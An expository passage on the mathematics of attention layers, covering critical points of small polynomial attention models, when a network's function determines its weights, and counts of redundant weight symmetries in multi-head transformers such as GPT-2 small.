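Here z is any nonzero number; at z = 0 the lines meet the singular part. On the first line, the head copies only the first entry of each token, so the second token of each training sequence has the value 0. Because z affects only the scores with that token, it does not change the loss.

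Both lines consist of saddles. Starting on the first line, change v to (1, τ) and the bottom-right entry of A to δ. The loss becomes

7.2 − 14.4τδ + 17z²τ² + 65τ²δ².

If τ is much smaller than δ, the term −14.4τδ outweighs the last two, and it can have either sign. The same calculation works for any two generic examples, since a change of coordinates for the tokens makes both S₁ and S₂ diagonal. It also shows that the zero-loss curve is always a real hyperbola. The model can thus fit any two generic examples exactly, so the bias towards the ramification locus does not arise. The ramification points are saddles rather than best fits.

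### How many of the 14 points are real

With three or more examples, the number of real critical points depends on the data. It is even because non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, and at least two because a best head exists and, for generic data, lies on the smooth part. Training therefore has between two and 14 smooth critical functions. The discriminant is the boundary between target points with different numbers of real critical points. For the ellipse, it is the diamond-shaped curve.

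The count of 14 does not show how many of these points are local minima. That number may depend on how distance is measured, as it did in an experiment with a different function space. Trager and colleagues studied rank-one 3 × 3 matrices, which are the functions of a small linear network, and measured distance with randomly chosen quadratic forms. All 2,000 trials had 39 complex critical points, but the number of real ones ranged from three to 13, and about 70% of the trials had more than one local minimum. With ordinary distance, by contrast, a generic target has exactly three critical points, all real, and only one is a local minimum.

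Linear networks trained with squared error have no local minima other than global ones, but Trager and colleagues show that this can fail for other convex losses if a narrow layer limits the rank. An attention head has a different function space, so the guarantee for linear networks does not carry over to it.

### From functions back to weights

Each critical function on the smooth part corresponds to a whole family of weight settings. On this part A is invertible, and the results on one lightning layer give all its equivalent weights. For a given pair (A, v), they are

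K any invertible 2 × 2 matrix, Q = λK⁻ᵀA, and v/λ in place of v, with λ any nonzero number.

The four entries of K and the number λ can vary freely, so the family has five dimensions. It has four separate pieces, one for each combination of signs of λ and the determinant of K, because neither can change sign without passing through zero. Flipping the signs of Q and v moves a setting to another piece, and so does flipping the signs of the first rows of K and Q.

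Every weight setting in the four pieces is a critical point. Minima in function space remain minima in weight space, and saddles remain saddles. If all 14 critical functions were real, their weight settings would form 14 × 4 = 56 five-dimensional pieces in the ten-dimensional weight space.

With two generic examples, the zero-loss functions form a hyperbola. The global minima in weight space form a six-dimensional set with eight pieces, four for each branch of the hyperbola. Five of the six dimensions come from equivalent weights. The sixth comes from moving along the hyperbola, and a third generic example removes it. With only one example, the zero-loss weights form an eight-dimensional set, and three of those dimensions come from the lack of data.

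### Critical points that the weights create

The critical points so far are pure in the sense of Trager and colleagues, because their functions are critical in function space. The weights also create spurious critical points, mostly at functions in the singular part. We can see this most simply by comparing two equivalent settings. Let the training set consist of the single sequence (1, 0), (0, 1) with targets 1 and 1, and let v = (1, 0).

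| | K | Q | A = KᵀQ | Loss | Slope for the second row of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | [0 1; 0 0] | [1 −1; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 −1] | 2 | (0, 0) |
| Second setting | [0 1; 1 0] | [1 −1; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 −1] | 2 | (−2, −2) |

Both heads output zero on the training sequence, because the first token has value 1 but every score with it is zero, and the second token has nonzero scores but its value is zero. At the first setting, all the slopes are zero, including those for K and v, so gradient descent makes no progress. At the second setting, gradient descent immediately changes the second row of Q, and changing that row to (1, 1) brings the loss to zero.

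The difference is in which changes to A are possible. A small change to K and Q changes A by approximately K̇ᵀQ + KᵀQ̇, where K̇ and Q̇ are the changes to K and Q. Trager and colleagues prove that for 2 × 2 matrices such changes can move A in all four directions unless K and Q are both singular. In the first setting both have rank one, so A can move in only three directions. The top row of A would have to become (t, t) for the loss to fall, but no small change to K and Q produces this to first order.

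The last column of the earlier table matters for the same reason. When K and Q both have rank one, A can move in only three directions, and to first order all three keep it within the set of rank-one matrices. So if a function is critical within the singular part and its quadratics have real factors, every weight setting that produces it with K and Q both of rank one is critical. The function in the example, with q₁ = rs and q₂ = −rs, lies in the plane of constant non-zero loss. The ten points and the six lines also produce spurious critical points in this way, but only where they are real and their quadratics have real factors.

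Critical points can also arise where the map from (A, v) to functions loses rank. Henry and colleagues showed that this happens only at the edge, where A = k⊗q and v = k up to scaling, and at the zero function. At a nonzero head on the edge, replacing v by v + w has the same first-order effect on the function as replacing A by A + w⊗q. Changing v therefore adds no new directions to those from changing A, which leaves four of the usual five directions in function space. If K and Q also have rank one, only the three directions along the edge remain. Such weights are critical whenever the loss is critical along the edge, even if it is not critical within the singular part as a whole, so the ten points in the table do not include all of these cases. For three or more generic examples, the loss has at least one critical point along the edge, because some function on the edge is closest to the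 target.

Training can stop at some weights that give the zero function, whatever the training set. Every slope is zero if v = 0 and KᵀQ = 0, or if K = Q = 0.

For generic data, all the spurious points with non-zero loss are saddles. In the example, replacing the second row of K by (ε, 0) leaves the function unchanged, but the slope for the second row of Q becomes (−2ε, −2ε). The new setting is therefore equivalent to the first but not critical for any nonzero ε, however small, so the first setting is a saddle by the criterion of Trager and colleagues. Similar small changes show that the other spurious points are saddles too.

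The spurious points therefore create no bad local minima in this model. With one or two generic examples, every local minimum has zero loss. With three or more, any local minimum that is not global must be one of the real points among the 14.

Whether a critical point counts as pure also depends on which space of functions we use. Trager and colleagues describe a variant that considers only the predictions on the training inputs. In the example with two sequences, the head can produce any generic set of four training outputs. The saddles with losses 7.2 and 0.53 are pure in function space but spurious in the space of training predictions, because squared error has only one critical point there.

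### How far the method extends

The number of equations grows quickly with token size. With one output number and two entries per token, four linear equations and the single resultant equation describe the coefficients. With three entries per token and 3 × 3 queries and keys, Alexandr and colleagues find that a minimal set of equations contains 10 linear, 20 cubic and 90 quartic ones. The counts of 14 and 10 apply only to the smallest model, and there is no corresponding table for heads of practical size.

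The main theorem applies to larger polynomial models, but it assumes a generic quadratic distance. The two lines in place of four isolated points show that actual training losses can violate this assumption. Marchetti and colleagues leave open which matrices H can arise from data. The theorem covers only smooth points, although their computations for this model include the singular part.

The counts depend on squared error, which makes the loss a quadratic distance. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which penalizes low probabilities for the correct next token. This loss is not quadratic in the coefficients, so the number of critical functions can be different. Networks with softmax can't be described by polynomials, so studying their landscapes requires other methods.

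## Stacked attention layers: what the function reveals about the weights

The function of a multilayer network maps the tokens entering the first layer to those leaving the last, so it does not determine which coordinates the layers use to pass tokens to each other. This freedom adds a family of equivalent weights that a single layer does not have. When the queries and keys are narrow, this family is by far the largest.

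### Weights in the coordinates of the input

Let layer i have key, query and value matrices Kᵢ, Qᵢ and Vᵢ, and let C be an invertible matrix. If we replace V₁ by CV₁, each output token x of the first layer becomes Cx. If we also replace K₂, Q₂ and V₂ by K₂C⁻¹, Q₂C⁻¹ and V₂C⁻¹, the second layer computes the same keys, queries and values as before, so the network's function does not change. This works for any two consecutive layers, with or without softmax.

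The effective weights remove this freedom by expressing every layer in the coordinates of the network's input. For p layers, they consist of the combined value map L and one score matrix Mᵢ per layer:

L = Vₚ⋯V₂V₁ and Mᵢ = (Vᵢ₋₁⋯V₁)ᵀ Aᵢ (Vᵢ₋₁⋯V₁), with M₁ = A₁.

Henry and colleagues, who call them virtual weights, show that the function depends on the weights only through L and M₁, ..., Mₚ. For two lightning layers, we can check this directly. Let S = XXᵀ and Y = SM₁X. The first layer outputs V₁Y, and the second turns this into V₂V₁ YYᵀ (V₁ᵀA₂V₁) Y = L YYᵀM₂Y. Substituting Y gives

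φ(X) = L S M₁ S M₁ᵀ S M₂ S M₁ X,

a polynomial of degree nine in the input. M₁ occurs three times because the second layer uses the first layer's output three times, for its keys, queries and values.

For example, let V₁ = [1 1; 0 1] and let A₂ be the identity, so that the second layer scores two tokens by their dot product. Then M₂ = V₁ᵀV₁ = [1 1; 1 2]. If we replace V₁ with the identity, A₂ with [1 1; 1 2] and V₂ with V₂V₁, the network has the same effective weights and computes the same function. If all layers have the same width and invertible value matrices, we can always rewrite the network this way, so that every value matrix except the last is the identity.

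### What a stack of lightning layers determines

Henry and colleagues prove that the function determines the effective weights of a lightning network up to rescaling, under three conditions:

- The sequences have at least three tokens.
- Every Mᵢ has rank two or more.
- None of M₂, ..., Mₚ is skew-symmetric, meaning equal to minus its own transpose.

L must also be nonzero, since otherwise the network computes the zero function whatever the score matrices are. Generic weights satisfy these conditions if the tokens in every layer have at least two entries and the query and key matrices have at least two rows. The rescalings multiply each Mᵢ by a nonzero number λᵢ and L by the number that compensates. Since M₁ occurs three times in the two-layer formula, doubling it multiplies the output by eight, and dividing L or M₂ by eight restores the function. In general, multiplying Mᵢ by λᵢ multiplies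 the output by λᵢ to the power 3ᵖ⁻ⁱ, so the exponent is larger for earlier layers.

In terms of the original weights, generic lightning networks therefore have exactly three kinds of symmetry: invertible transformations of each layer's queries and keys, invertible changes of coordinates between consecutive layers, and the rescalings.

A sequence with only one nonzero token x shows how the function can separate the layers. For two layers, the output for that token is

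(xᵀM₁x)³ (xᵀM₂x) Lx.

For generic weights, we can match each quadratic factor to its layer by counting how often it occurs, because the factorization is unique. With three layers, the factors occur nine times, three times and once. But xᵀMᵢx depends only on the symmetric part of Mᵢ, the average of Mᵢ and its transpose, so determining the skew-symmetric part requires inputs with several nonzero tokens. Henry and colleagues recover it one layer at a time by comparing particular terms of the polynomial, in a proof they describe as highly technical.

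### Counting the redundant weights

A network of two lightning layers with tokens of width four and 4 × 4 queries and keys has 96 weights, in three 4 × 4 matrices per layer. L, M₁ and M₂ have 48 entries between them, and the two rescalings reduce this to a 46-dimensional function space. The other 50 dimensions are flat directions, of which 32 come from the queries and keys, 16 from the change of coordinates between the layers and two from the rescalings.

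If all p layers have width d, and K and Q have a ≤ d rows, each layer has 2ad + d² weights. L contributes d² dimensions to the function space. Each Mᵢ has rank at most a and contributes 2ad − a², from which its rescaling takes away one. The dimension is therefore

d² + p(2ad − a² − 1).

| Layers, width, rows of K and Q | Weights | Dimension of function space | Flat directions from queries and keys | Flat directions between layers | Rescalings |
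|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | 96 | 46 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 12, 64, 64 | 147,456 | 53,236 | 49,152 | 45,056 | 12 |
| 12, 64, 8 | 61,440 | 15,604 | 768 | 45,056 | 12 |

With full-width queries and keys, a network of p layers has 3pd² weights and a function space of dimension (p + 1)d² − p, so the ratio of weights to dimensions approaches 3 for wide networks with many layers. Henry and colleagues give a ratio of 3/2 because they count 3d²/2 weights per layer, but by their own definitions a layer has three d × d matrices and therefore 3d² weights.

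A single layer with a head of this size had only 65 flat directions, but in a stack of twelve, shown in the last row of the table, three quarters of the weights are redundant. Almost all of them are redundant because of the changes of coordinates between layers. The 4,096 entries of each intermediate value matrix only set the coordinates in which the next layer receives its tokens.

### The conjecture for softmax

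Softmax preserves the first two symmetries, since neither changes any score. For a single layer, it rules out rescaling. Henry and colleagues conjectured that it also rules out rescaling in deep networks, so that for generic weights the function determines L and every Mᵢ exactly. If they are right, the function space gains one dimension per layer, so in the example with 96 weights it has 48 dimensions instead of 46.

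They tested the predicted dimension on softmax networks with two layers, three tokens, two rows in K and Q, and token widths from 3 to 10. No finite list of coefficients describes a softmax network, so they evaluated each network on 250 random inputs and computed the rank of the Jacobian of all the outputs with respect to the weights, at a random weight setting. This rank is the number of independent directions in weight space that change some output to first order. The rank equaled the predicted dimension at all eight widths. At width 10, the network has 280 weights and the predicted dimension is 172.

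The experiment supports the dimension formula but could not have confirmed the whole conjecture, because the rank of the Jacobian reveals only flat directions, not separate equivalent settings such as the two sides of the swap in a rank-one lightning head. For instance, if exp(s²) replaces the exponential in softmax, Mᵢ and −Mᵢ give the same attention weights, yet this does not lower the rank. Henry and colleagues exclude this function by requiring the normalizing function to be one-to-one, but the experiment would also have missed other isolated equivalences.

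In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) called the identifiability of deep nonlinear attention an open problem. Konda has since proved the conjecture for softmax and every other real-analytic normalizing function, meaning one that equals a convergent power series near every point.

### How the proof recovers one layer after another

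Konda's theorem requires that L is not zero and that no Mᵢ is zero or skew-symmetric. For softmax, the condition on the Mᵢ does not apply to the last layer. Two tokens are enough, and the score matrices can have rank one, which the theorem for lightning networks does not allow.

In the coordinates of the effective weights, every layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens, and L acts only at the end. If all tokens are the same vector m, every average is also m, so the output is Lm. Varying m therefore determines L.

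Now separate two tokens slightly, to m + εz and m − εz. The scores of a token x with these two tokens differ by 2ε zᵀM₁x. Softmax turns a difference of 2u between two scores into attention weights that differ by tanh u, so the first layer replaces x by

m + εz · tanh(ε zᵀM₁x).

Setting x to each of the two tokens in turn gives their new positions. For small ε, two things happen:

- The average of the two tokens moves from m to about m + ε²(zᵀM₁m)z.
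- Half the gap between them shrinks from εz to about ε³(zᵀM₁z)z.

The second layer does the same to tokens that are only about ε³ apart, so its effect on the average begins at order ε⁶. The ε² term in the average of the network's outputs therefore comes only from the first layer and equals (zᵀM₁m)Lz. Varying m and z gives every entry of M₁.

Once we know M₁, we can compute the first layer's contribution exactly and subtract it. The leading term of the remainder has order ε⁶ and equals (zᵀM₁z)²(zᵀM₂m)Lz. We know every factor except zᵀM₂m, so this term determines M₂. The third layer first contributes at order ε¹⁸, the fourth at ε⁵⁴, and layer i at order 2·3ⁱ⁻¹. The condition on the score matrices guarantees that zᵀMᵢz is nonzero for most z, so some gap between the tokens remains at the next layer.

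A network whose tokens are single numbers shows how quickly these effects shrink. In this example, all the weights in three softmax layers equal one, and the input tokens are 1.1 and 0.9.

| Layer | Half the gap between the tokens it receives | Change it makes to their average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00997 |
| 2 | 0.00099 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶, so a computer evaluating the network on these tokens would lose the third layer's contribution to rounding. In exact arithmetic, that contribution would determine the third score matrix.

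The argument relies on power series, and Konda shows that it fails for the function exp(s·exp(−1/s²)), with its value at s = 0 set to one. This function is positive, smooth and strictly increasing, but all its derivatives are zero at s = 0, so its power series there is the same as that of a constant. A layer that normalizes with this function depends on its score matrix, but the layer's power series around the zero input does not. The conjecture remains open for such functions.

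### From a symmetric function to symmetric layers

A complete description of the equivalent weights can turn a fact about the whole function into a fact about each layer. Suppose that applying an invertible matrix g to every input token has the effect of applying g to every output token. Feeding the transformed tokens into a network with effective weights L and Mᵢ is the same as feeding the original tokens into a network with Lg and gᵀMᵢg. Transforming the outputs instead gives a network with gL and the original Mᵢ. These two networks compute the same function, so if the function determines the effective weights,

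gᵀMᵢg = Mᵢ

in every layer. Each layer's scores are thus unchanged when g acts on all tokens. For example, if g exchanges the two entries of each token, every score matrix has the form [a b; b a].

Shahverdi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If equivalent weights differ only by transformations between layers, then a network whose function respects a symmetry also respects it layer by layer, for some action of the symmetry on the intermediate tokens. They relax the assumption for weights that come from a smaller network, because symmetric functions are special and may have no generic weights. For attention, they could rely only on the theorem for lightning networks. Konda's conditions are explicit, so one can check whether a particular single-head softmax network with a symmetric function meets them.

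Trained networks respect a symmetry only approximately. Shahverdi and colleagues trained a small image autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with an additional penalty for treating mirror images differently. When they mirrored an image, the attention patterns of most of the eight heads in its attention layer were approximately mirrored too, and two heads exchanged roles. This illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it, because the theorem assumes exact symmetry.

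### When one layer erases those after it

If Mᵢ = 0, all scores in layer i are equal, so the layer replaces every token with the average of all tokens. The later layers then receive identical tokens and leave them unchanged. The score matrices of those later layers have no effect, so the fiber contains every possible choice of these matrices.

With two tokens, a skew-symmetric score matrix has the same effect. Take a three-layer network with identity value matrices and M₂ = [0 1; −1 0], whose second layer receives the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first token has score 0 with itself and −1 with the second, and the second token has score 1 with the first and 0 with itself. Each token's score with the first is therefore one higher than its score with the second, so both put weight 0.73 on the first and 0.27 on the second. Both become (0.73, 0.27), and because they are now equal, the third layer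 leaves them unchanged for any M₃.

This happens for any two tokens x₁ and x₂ when M is skew-symmetric. The scores x₁ᵀMx₁ and x₂ᵀMx₂ are then zero, and x₂ᵀMx₁ = −x₁ᵀMx₂, so the difference between a token's two scores is the same for both tokens. The function still determines M₂ through the average that the two tokens share, but it does not constrain M₃ at all.

Adding a third token, (0, 0), to the example prevents the erasure. The second layer then outputs roughly (0.42, 0.16), (0.58, 0.21) and (0.33, 0.33), so the tokens still differ when they reach the third layer. Konda proves that with three or more tokens, a softmax layer makes all tokens equal for every input only if its score matrix is zero. This result leads to a complete list of the fibers for two layers. For deeper networks with three or more tokens, some exceptional cases remain open, including stacks that mix skew-symmetric matrices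 with symmetric matrices of rank one.

Erasure also affects training. Suppose K₁ = Q₁ = 0. The gradients of the loss with respect to K₁ and Q₁ are then zero, as in a single layer, and so are the gradients for all later queries and keys, because those layers receive identical tokens. Gradient descent can change only the value matrices, so the network remains a linear function of the average token throughout training, whatever the data. The usual random initialization avoids this, but a network with small initial queries and keys starts close to this state.

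Near the point where all queries and keys are zero, many weight settings compute nearly the same function, uniform averaging. Konda quantifies this with the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which is lower when more of the nearby settings have almost the same loss. The calculation fixes the value matrices at the identity, gives K and Q one row each, and takes uniform averaging as the target. At the zero point, the coefficient is d/2 for any number of layers. It would be pd/2 if one could observe the outputs of all p layers separately. The coefficient is lower without those observations because the first layer alone can produce uniform averaging, so the weights in the other layers can vary without changing the final output. Konda notes that conclusions about training speed would require a separate analysis of the dynamics.

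### Identifiable but hard to measure

A proof that the function determines the weights assumes that we know the function exactly. Konda shows that for generic softmax networks with one, two, three and four layers, it is necessary and sufficient to know the function's power series around the zero input up to degree 3, 7, 19 and 55, respectively, to determine the weights. The terms of lower degree do not depend on the last score matrix. A three-layer network with two tokens of four entries each already has 657,800 monomials of degree 19, so estimating their coefficients from data is not a practical way to recover the weights.

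A second measure is how strongly the outputs respond when the weights change. Konda multiplies all queries and keys by a small number t and keeps the value matrices at the identity. The scores are then proportional to t². The powers for each layer follow from the earlier calculation for two tokens, now with the input tokens at a fixed distance from each other:

| Layer | Gap between the tokens it receives | Its effect on the average | Sensitivity to its queries and keys |
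|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | t² | t |
| 2 | t² | t⁶ | t⁵ |
| 3 | t⁸ | t¹⁸ | t¹⁷ |
| 4 | t²⁶ | t⁵⁴ | t⁵³ |

The sensitivity is one power of t lower than the effect because it is a derivative with respect to K or Q, and both are proportional to t. Halving t makes the output 32 times less sensitive to the second layer's queries and keys, and 131,072 times less sensitive to the third layer's.

This can mislead the rank test that Henry and colleagues used. Konda applied such a test to a three-layer network of width four with two rows in K and Q, on 48 random sequences of four tokens. This network also has 96 weights, so its weight space has 96 dimensions. Of these, 44 are exactly flat, 12 because of the queries and keys and 32 because of the changes of coordinates between layers. The true rank is therefore 52. At t = 0.06, however, a test that ignores singular values below 10⁻¹⁰ times the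 largest finds a rank of only 40. It leaves out all 12 directions that belong to the third layer, whose weakest singular value is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁸. Calculations with 120 digits recovered all 52.

Even a single unknown number can be hard to estimate. In another experiment, Konda took a two-layer network with one-number tokens and treated everything as known except the second layer's query and key weights, which both equaled 0.1. Konda then estimated this number from the average output, which was close to 1, after adding random noise. With noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the typical error was 0.5%. With noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, still less than a millionth of the output, the typical error was 131%, which made the estimate useless.

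These difficulties come from tokens that have become nearly identical, and a single layer avoids them if one chooses the inputs well. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes a method for one softmax head that first finds the value matrix. It then uses a single sequence of tokens in general position, none of them a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one. If the value matrix has full rank, the output reveals all the attention weights wᵢⱼ, and their logarithms give differences between scores:

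log(wᵢⱼ / wᵢₖ) = sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ.

The tokens can be far apart, so the method doesn't depend on tiny effects. *Finite Probes Suffice* also proves that finitely many inputs are enough to identify networks with several layers and heads. But an experimenter chooses only the tokens that enter the first layer. If that layer moves them close together, the second layer's attention scores have little influence on the output, whichever measurements the experimenter chooses.

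Konda's calculations use fixed weights without training, and it is unknown how often trained networks are this insensitive. Large attention scores can keep tokens distinct, because a token that attends almost entirely to one other token copies it instead of averaging. A change to some weights may therefore have no visible effect on the output either because of an exact symmetry or because those weights have only a weak influence, and measurements with limited precision may not distinguish the two.

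### Parts of a transformer that the theorems leave out

Konda's softmax networks, like the lightning models, have one head per layer and no skip connections or feed-forward layers. In both, every token attends to every other, whereas language models that generate text use a mask that restricts each token to itself and earlier ones.

*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves that a single layer with several heads generically has no symmetries beyond permutations of the heads and changes of basis within each head.

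*Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) proves that skip connections break the continuous symmetries of certain polynomial networks without attention, leaving only finitely many equivalent settings for generic weights. Shahverdi and colleagues point out that skip connections also make networks less identifiable, because setting a layer's contribution to zero changes the effective depth. This is compatible with the first result because it concerns special weights.

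Skip connections can also counteract the merging of tokens, since they carry each token's previous value forward. The powers 1, 5, 17 and 53 therefore describe pure attention and may not hold for a complete transformer.

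## Multi-head attention in a full-size transformer: counting the equivalent weights

Transformers run several attention heads side by side in each layer and add up their outputs. Head h has its own matrices Qₕ, Kₕ and Vₕ, each with a rows and d columns. It also has an output matrix Oₕ with d rows and a columns, which brings the head's result back to the width of the tokens. With Aₕ = KₕᵀQₕ and Bₕ = OₕVₕ, the output for token i is

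yᵢ = Σₕ Bₕ Σⱼ wₕᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where softmax turns the scores xⱼᵀAₕxᵢ into the weights wₕᵢⱼ. With H heads, a is usually d/H. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with d = 768, H = 12 and a = 64.

The formula shows three kinds of symmetry:

- Each head's queries and keys have the same symmetry as in a single head, with a separate invertible a × a matrix Cₕ for each head.
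- Each head's values and outputs allow another invertible matrix Dₕ, with DₕVₕ in place of Vₕ and OₕDₕ⁻¹ in place of Oₕ.
- The heads can change places, because the layer only adds them up.

### Why one layer has no other symmetries

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that this list is complete for generic weights. They showed that two softmax layers that compute the same function on sequences of every length differ only by the three kinds of symmetry if a is at most d, every Aₕ and Bₕ has rank a, and no two heads of the same layer have the same Aₕ. Randomly initialized weights meet these conditions almost surely.

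The main step is to show that heads are independent, meaning that if heads with different attention matrices add up to zero on every input, then every Bₕ is zero. Subtracting one layer from another that computes the same function gives a layer with 2H heads that always outputs zero. A head whose attention matrix occurs only once among them would have Bₕ = 0, which the rank condition excludes. Each head in the first layer therefore matches a head in the second, with the same Aₕ and Bₕ. As with a single head, two factorizations of these products can differ only by an invertible matrix.

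Two tokens are enough to see why heads are independent. Let the tokens be x and x + z. Head h gives the second token the weight σ(sₕ), where sₕ = zᵀAₕx and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the output for the first token is

Σₕ Bₕx + Σₕ σ(sₕ) Bₕz.

Suppose this is zero for all x and z. Setting z = 0 shows that the first sum is always zero, so the second is too. If we multiply x by a growing number t, each σ(tsₕ) approaches 0 or 1, and the remaining difference is about e^(−t|sₕ|). If the |sₕ| are all different and nonzero, the head with the smallest one approaches its limit most slowly. No other head can cancel its remainder, so Bₕz must be zero for that head. Repeating the argument shows that Bₕz is zero for the other heads, one by one.

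This argument fails for two heads with opposite attention matrices, A and −A, and the same B. Since σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, the pair's output on two tokens is B(x₁ + x₂) for every A. On three tokens the output depends on A, so it matters that the theorem covers longer sequences.

The theorem also applies to language models that mask later tokens. The last token still attends to the whole sequence, as it would without a mask. An unmasked layer applies the same rule at every position, so its last output alone determines the layer.

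If two heads have the same attention matrix, only the sum of their B matrices affects the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this to split one head into two, which receive shares α and 1 − α of its B matrix. When two heads of size 64 have the same attention matrix, their values and outputs behave like those of one head with 128 rows, so the number of flat directions from values and outputs rises from 2 × 64² = 8,192 to 128² = 16,384.

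Two later works reach the same conclusion about generic weights. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, a 2026 workshop paper, also derives the dimension of the function space. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, assume full column rank and a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. They also tested transformations on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, while invalid ones caused large errors. These tests confirm the listed symmetries, but they covered only some transformations and can't rule out an unlisted symmetry, so the claim that the list is complete depends on the proofs.

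### A layer of GPT-2 small

In Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, the same two researchers add that the symmetries act freely on generic weights: only the trivial transformation leaves such a setting where it is. The number of flat directions therefore equals the number of free entries in the matrices Cₕ and Dₕ. For one layer of GPT-2 small, with biases left out, this gives:

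| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 × 768² | 2,359,296 |
| Flat directions | 12 × 2 × 64² | 98,304 (4.2%) |
| Dimension of function space | difference | 2,260,992 |
| Orderings of the heads | 12! | 479,001,600 |

The fiber has more separate pieces than there are orderings of the heads. As in the smallest attention model, matrices with positive and negative determinants lie in separate pieces, so each of the 24 matrices Cₕ and Dₕ doubles the number. A generic layer of this size therefore has 2²⁴ × 12!, or about 8 × 10¹⁵, separate copies of its valley, each with 98,304 dimensions.

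Twelve such layers have 1,179,648 flat directions. This matches the "over 1.1 million" that Wang and Wang report for a transformer with 110 million parameters. The flat directions equal only about 1% of the parameter count, which also includes embeddings and feed-forward layers.

A convention can remove the flat directions. If the first 64 columns of Kₕ form an invertible matrix, choosing its inverse as Cₕ turns that block into the identity. The same works for Vₕ. This fixes 98,304 entries, and for generic weights the function determines the rest up to the order of the heads.

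At GPT-2 size, only one in 24 query and key weights is redundant, so removing more than that changes what the layer can compute. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) starts from this redundancy and examines whether half of the query and key weights can be saved. Using one matrix for both queries and keys makes two tokens score each other equally and prevents a token from having a negative score with itself. SS instead arranges the heads in a ring, where each head's matrix produces its own queries and its neighbor's keys, and states that this is a different family of functions. In small experiments the ring performed competitively, but on a recall task its sudden improvement came after 2,171 steps on average, compared with 1,632 for separate matrices.

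### Why the redundant share is so small

In the stacked lightning networks that Henry and colleagues studied, up to two thirds of the weights are redundant when queries and keys have full width. Narrow heads and skip connections explain most of the difference in redundancy between these networks and ordinary transformers.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates how the number of heads affects the share of redundant weights. Kₕ and Qₕ together have 2ad entries, of which a² are redundant, and the same holds for Vₕ and Oₕ. The redundant share is therefore a/(2d), or 1/(2H) when a = d/H. This is one half for a single head of full width and 1/24 for 12 heads.

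Skip connections remove most of the freedom to change coordinates between layers. Without them, this freedom gives 589,824 flat directions between each pair of consecutive layers at width 768. With a skip connection, a layer passes on x + f(x), where f(x) is the output of its attention heads. If only the coordinates of f(x) changed, the layer would be adding two vectors in different coordinates, so any change has to apply to the whole network at once. If the input and output coordinates are fixed, no such change is possible for generic weights.

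The following table compares networks with 12 layers of width 768. Each has 28,311,552 attention weights, and only the symmetries described so far count.

| Network | Flat directions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One head of size 768 per layer, no skip connections | 20,643,840 | 73% |
| 12 heads of size 64 per layer, no skip connections | 7,667,712 | 27% |
| 12 heads of size 64 per layer, with skip connections | 1,179,648 | 4.2% |

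The first share is higher than two thirds because these layers have a separate output matrix, which the lightning networks lack.

Fewer flat directions mean a larger function space for the same number of weights. With d = 768, the function space has 1,179,648 dimensions for one head, 1,769,472 for two and 2,260,992 for 12. Morrow points out that this complicates explanations of why multiple heads work well. Different heads can attend to different things, which is the usual explanation, but a layer with more heads also has more weights that affect its function.

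*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* varied the number of heads at a fixed number of parameters and measured how many bits the model could memorize. The number of bits per parameter depended on the number of heads, but dividing the bits by the dimension of the function space instead removed most of this variation. This dimension therefore appears to measure memorization capacity better than the number of weights does. The experiment doesn't address other benefits of multiple heads.

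### Rotary position encoding

Attention as described so far ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers need a way to encode positions. The original transformer adds to each token a fixed vector built from sines and cosines of the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that this leaves the equivalent weights unchanged, because it only shifts the inputs. GPT-2's learned position vectors also just shift the inputs, so the count above still holds.

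Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, acts inside the scores. It groups the a entries of each query and key into a/2 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. The score of token i with token j becomes

sᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀ KᵀRᵢ₋ⱼQ xᵢ,

where Rₙ rotates every pair by the angle for distance n.

Now replace K by CK and Q by C⁻ᵀQ. The middle of the formula becomes CᵀRₙC⁻ᵀ, which equals Rₙ only if Cᵀ commutes with Rₙ. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, a matrix that commutes with every Rₙ can't mix them. Within one pair, it can only rotate and rescale, so it has the form [p −q; q p]. This leaves two free numbers per pair and 64 per head, where there were 4,096 before. Values and outputs keep their full symmetry, so a layer of GPT-2 size with rotary encoding has

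12 × (64 + 4,096) = 49,920

flat directions, or 2.1% of its weights.

The two-token example from the first section shows how rotary encoding breaks the old symmetry. There, C = [1 1; 0 1] changed the first token's key from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and the second token's query from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and their dot product stayed at 2. Suppose rotary encoding rotates this pair of coordinates by 90 degrees per position. Relative to the key, the query (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) and the query (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), so the transformation now changes the score from 0 to 1.

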